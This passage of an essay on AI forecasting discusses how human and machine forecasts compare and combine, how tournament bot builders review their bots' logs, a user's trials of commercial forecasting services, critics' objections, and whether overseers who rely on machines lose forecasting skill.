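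They then compared 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench with those of recent GPT-5 models and found an error correlation of 0.96, which fell to 0.50 when the model was asked to take a contrary view. The high correlation is less discouraging than it looks, because forecasts of a single event share most of their error through the outcome. If an event with a 30% chance happens, forecasts of 25% and 35% miss by 75 and 65 points in the same direction, although one was too low and the other too high. The human forecasts in this analysis also had a mean squared error of 0.514, twice the error from answering 50% every time, so something about the data or the scale is unusual. Tiwari and colleagues avoid the problem of the shared outcome by testing directly whether the combination predicts outcomes better.

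They also found that a model's forecast is more useful if the model makes it before seeing the existing forecast. When they showed the model the existing forecast first, the improvement available from combining the two fell by about half. They tested models, but the same probably holds for people, so an organization that wants a person's judgment to add something should collect it before showing them the machine's forecast.

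Participants in these trials didn't have any of the specialized systems that now match professional forecasters, so the trials don't show whether an ordinary user, or even a professional, would improve on such a system's forecasts.

### What bot builders know and check

Interviews with people who build forecasting bots suggest that people can still help by finding data the bots cannot reach. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 prize winners from the Metaculus bot tournaments. Several said their bots could not reach the best data. Some of it is in interactive dashboards that show the right figure only after a user has clicked through several filters. One builder worked out that a question about plywood prices called for the current price at Home Depot, an American hardware chain. A person could look that up in a minute, but the chain's website makes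 automated access difficult.

In the interviews, builders also described how they oversee their bots. Tournament rules forbid builders from changing a bot's forecast, so they check the program and improve it for later questions. One two-person team spent half or more of its development time reading records of what its bot had done. Once the bots were running, most builders spent far less time reading these records. One spent ten minutes a day and another a couple of hours a month.

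Bot builders mostly reviewed the unusual cases. One looked at forecasts that were far from the Metaculus community's and asked himself, "Is my bot being very smart or very dumb?" Another called his reviewing "vibes-based". Some builders with forecasting experience made their own forecasts and compared them with the bot's. One bot produced about 10 megabytes of records for each forecast. If that were all plain text, it would be about 1.7 million words and take more than a hundred hours to read.

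Checking only unusual forecasts misses errors that produce ordinary-looking numbers. In one bot, a programming mistake overwrote part of the model's instructions, but the model still gave an answer that showed no sign of the problem. Comparison with a crowd also becomes less useful as bots improve, because a difference may mean that the crowd is wrong. Testing on past questions could find hidden faults, but only two builders described doing it. One test of a hundred questions costs about $100, which is a lot when the best possible prize is a few thousand dollars, and the results are noisy.

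Many builders had tried, with mixed results, to write their own forecasting habits into their bots, much as Ought had hoped that software would learn from its users' reasoning. One former professional forecaster had his bot make 54 forecasts from low, middle and high scenarios, but it was among the less successful in the group. One of the best performers said that whenever he tried something elaborate, it did worse than leaving the model alone. He did find worked examples useful, and added one to his bot's instructions after it handled a question unusually well by noticing that a web page's author had changed jobs and probably stopped updating it.

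### A forecast for eight dollars

Commercial systems let people get automated forecasts without building a forecasting system themselves. In July 2026 Alexander asked FutureSearch's system for the probability that a new project to end respiratory infections would halve the rate of colds in the US by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, and put the probability at 7%. The accompanying explanation listed four obstacles: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's timetable left little time for trials and approval, people might not bother with preventive treatment for a mild illness, and nobody measures the national rate of colds well enough to confirm that it had halved.

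The system cited 212 sources. Reading them at three minutes each would take more than ten hours, so few users would check more than a handful. If one source contained a decisive error, a user who read ten at random would have less than a 5% chance of finding it.

Alexander compared the final number with other forecasts instead. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. This is a sensible check for someone with little time, and it would expose a bizarre answer. But it doesn't show that the reasoning is sound, since all three forecasts could rest on the same evidence and contain the same mistake. The outcome won't be known until 2040.

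He also asked about a treaty between the US and China to slow AI development, enforced by verifying what data centres do. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. The movement he belongs to had put much of its money and effort into such a treaty. He rejected the forecasts, arguing that the question was unlike those the systems had been shown to forecast well, and that AI experts had predicted AI's course better than superforecasters had. He admitted that rejecting them was "a bad look" in an essay criticizing others for ignoring such systems.

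His reasons deserve some weight, because a user who can't judge a rationale should look at past accuracy on similar questions. But the experts' better record is on questions about AI progress, and the treaty depends mainly on relations between two governments. Alexander also seems to have applied a stricter standard to the answer he disliked, since he accepted the forecast about colds even though no record exists for 2040.

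He could also have kept his plans without rejecting the forecast. A 1% chance of success may be worth pursuing if success would matter enough, and the chance may depend on how hard people work for it. He could have asked how much the probability would rise if the movement doubled its spending. Automated forecasters have been tested least on causal questions like this one.

### Whether to leave forecasting to machines

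Good Judgment argues for combining superforecasters with AI, a conclusion in which it has a commercial interest. Besides objecting to ForecastBench, it points out that benchmarks leave out the work of choosing the right questions. Warren Hatch, speaking for the company, told the *New York Times* that people will remain useful where data are sparse and conditions are changing, because "machines are backward looking by definition".

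Hatch's argument has some support from the tests in which more capable models kept extending a trend that was about to break. But human forecasters also start from past base rates, and a language model can read this morning's news. If Hatch is right, adding people should help most on unusual questions with little data. Researchers could test this by comparing the machine's forecasts alone with combined human and machine forecasts, separately for questions with plenty of data and questions with little.

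The economist and writer Tim Harford raises a different objection in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). He argues that the process of forecasting is often valuable apart from the number it produces. Planning exercises bring experts and decision-makers together to think through what could happen. Someone who just asks a machine for a forecast misses this, as someone who has a language model write an essay misses the thinking that goes into drafting it. He cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments reduced political polarization.

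Harford also worries about who controls the systems. A company or government whose forecasts people trust may be able to bring about the future it predicts. Neither objection depends on the machines being inaccurate, so greater accuracy would not resolve them. Both apply more to decisions that people have to understand and defend than to routine questions, such as next month's sales.

### Overseers who stop forecasting

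Practice has not followed the order Ought proposed in 2020. The assistants in the trials resemble its second stage, in which software makes suggestions. Commercial users can now go straight to something like the third, in which the software does the reasoning and the user oversees it. But Ought expected users to inspect and correct parts of that reasoning, whereas Alexander mostly compared final numbers and the bot builders mostly read the forecasts that looked strange.

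Ought's gradual approach would also have kept users practising while the software improved. Skipping the middle stage could leave overseers without the skill they need. The builders who checked their bots against their own forecasts could do so because they already knew how to forecast. If the finding from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition is right, people also need some skill to benefit from a machine's forecast.

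There is little direct evidence that using machines erodes this skill. Ming measured brain activity in seven volunteers and found that those who adopted the model's answer showed about 43% less of a signal sometimes associated with mental effort than those working without a model. This is very weak evidence, since researchers dispute what the signal means, and less effort in one session doesn't show a lasting loss of ability. To test this properly, researchers would have to have some people forecast unaided for months while others only reviewed a machine's work, then compare how well both groups forecast and find errors.

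Software could be designed to keep people thinking, but users may not like it. Ming gave a separate group of 30 people a small model that responded with questions instead of answers. Nine of them reasoned back and forth with it, a somewhat larger share than in the main study. The people who would otherwise have copied an answer did no better than people working alone. Participants rated their satisfaction at about one or two out of ten.

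A less intrusive method would be to have overseers forecast a random tenth of the questions before seeing the machine's answer. This would give them practice and produce independent forecasts to combine with the machine's. It would also track their accuracy over time, although with only a hundred such questions a year, a few surprising outcomes could hide a small or moderate decline.
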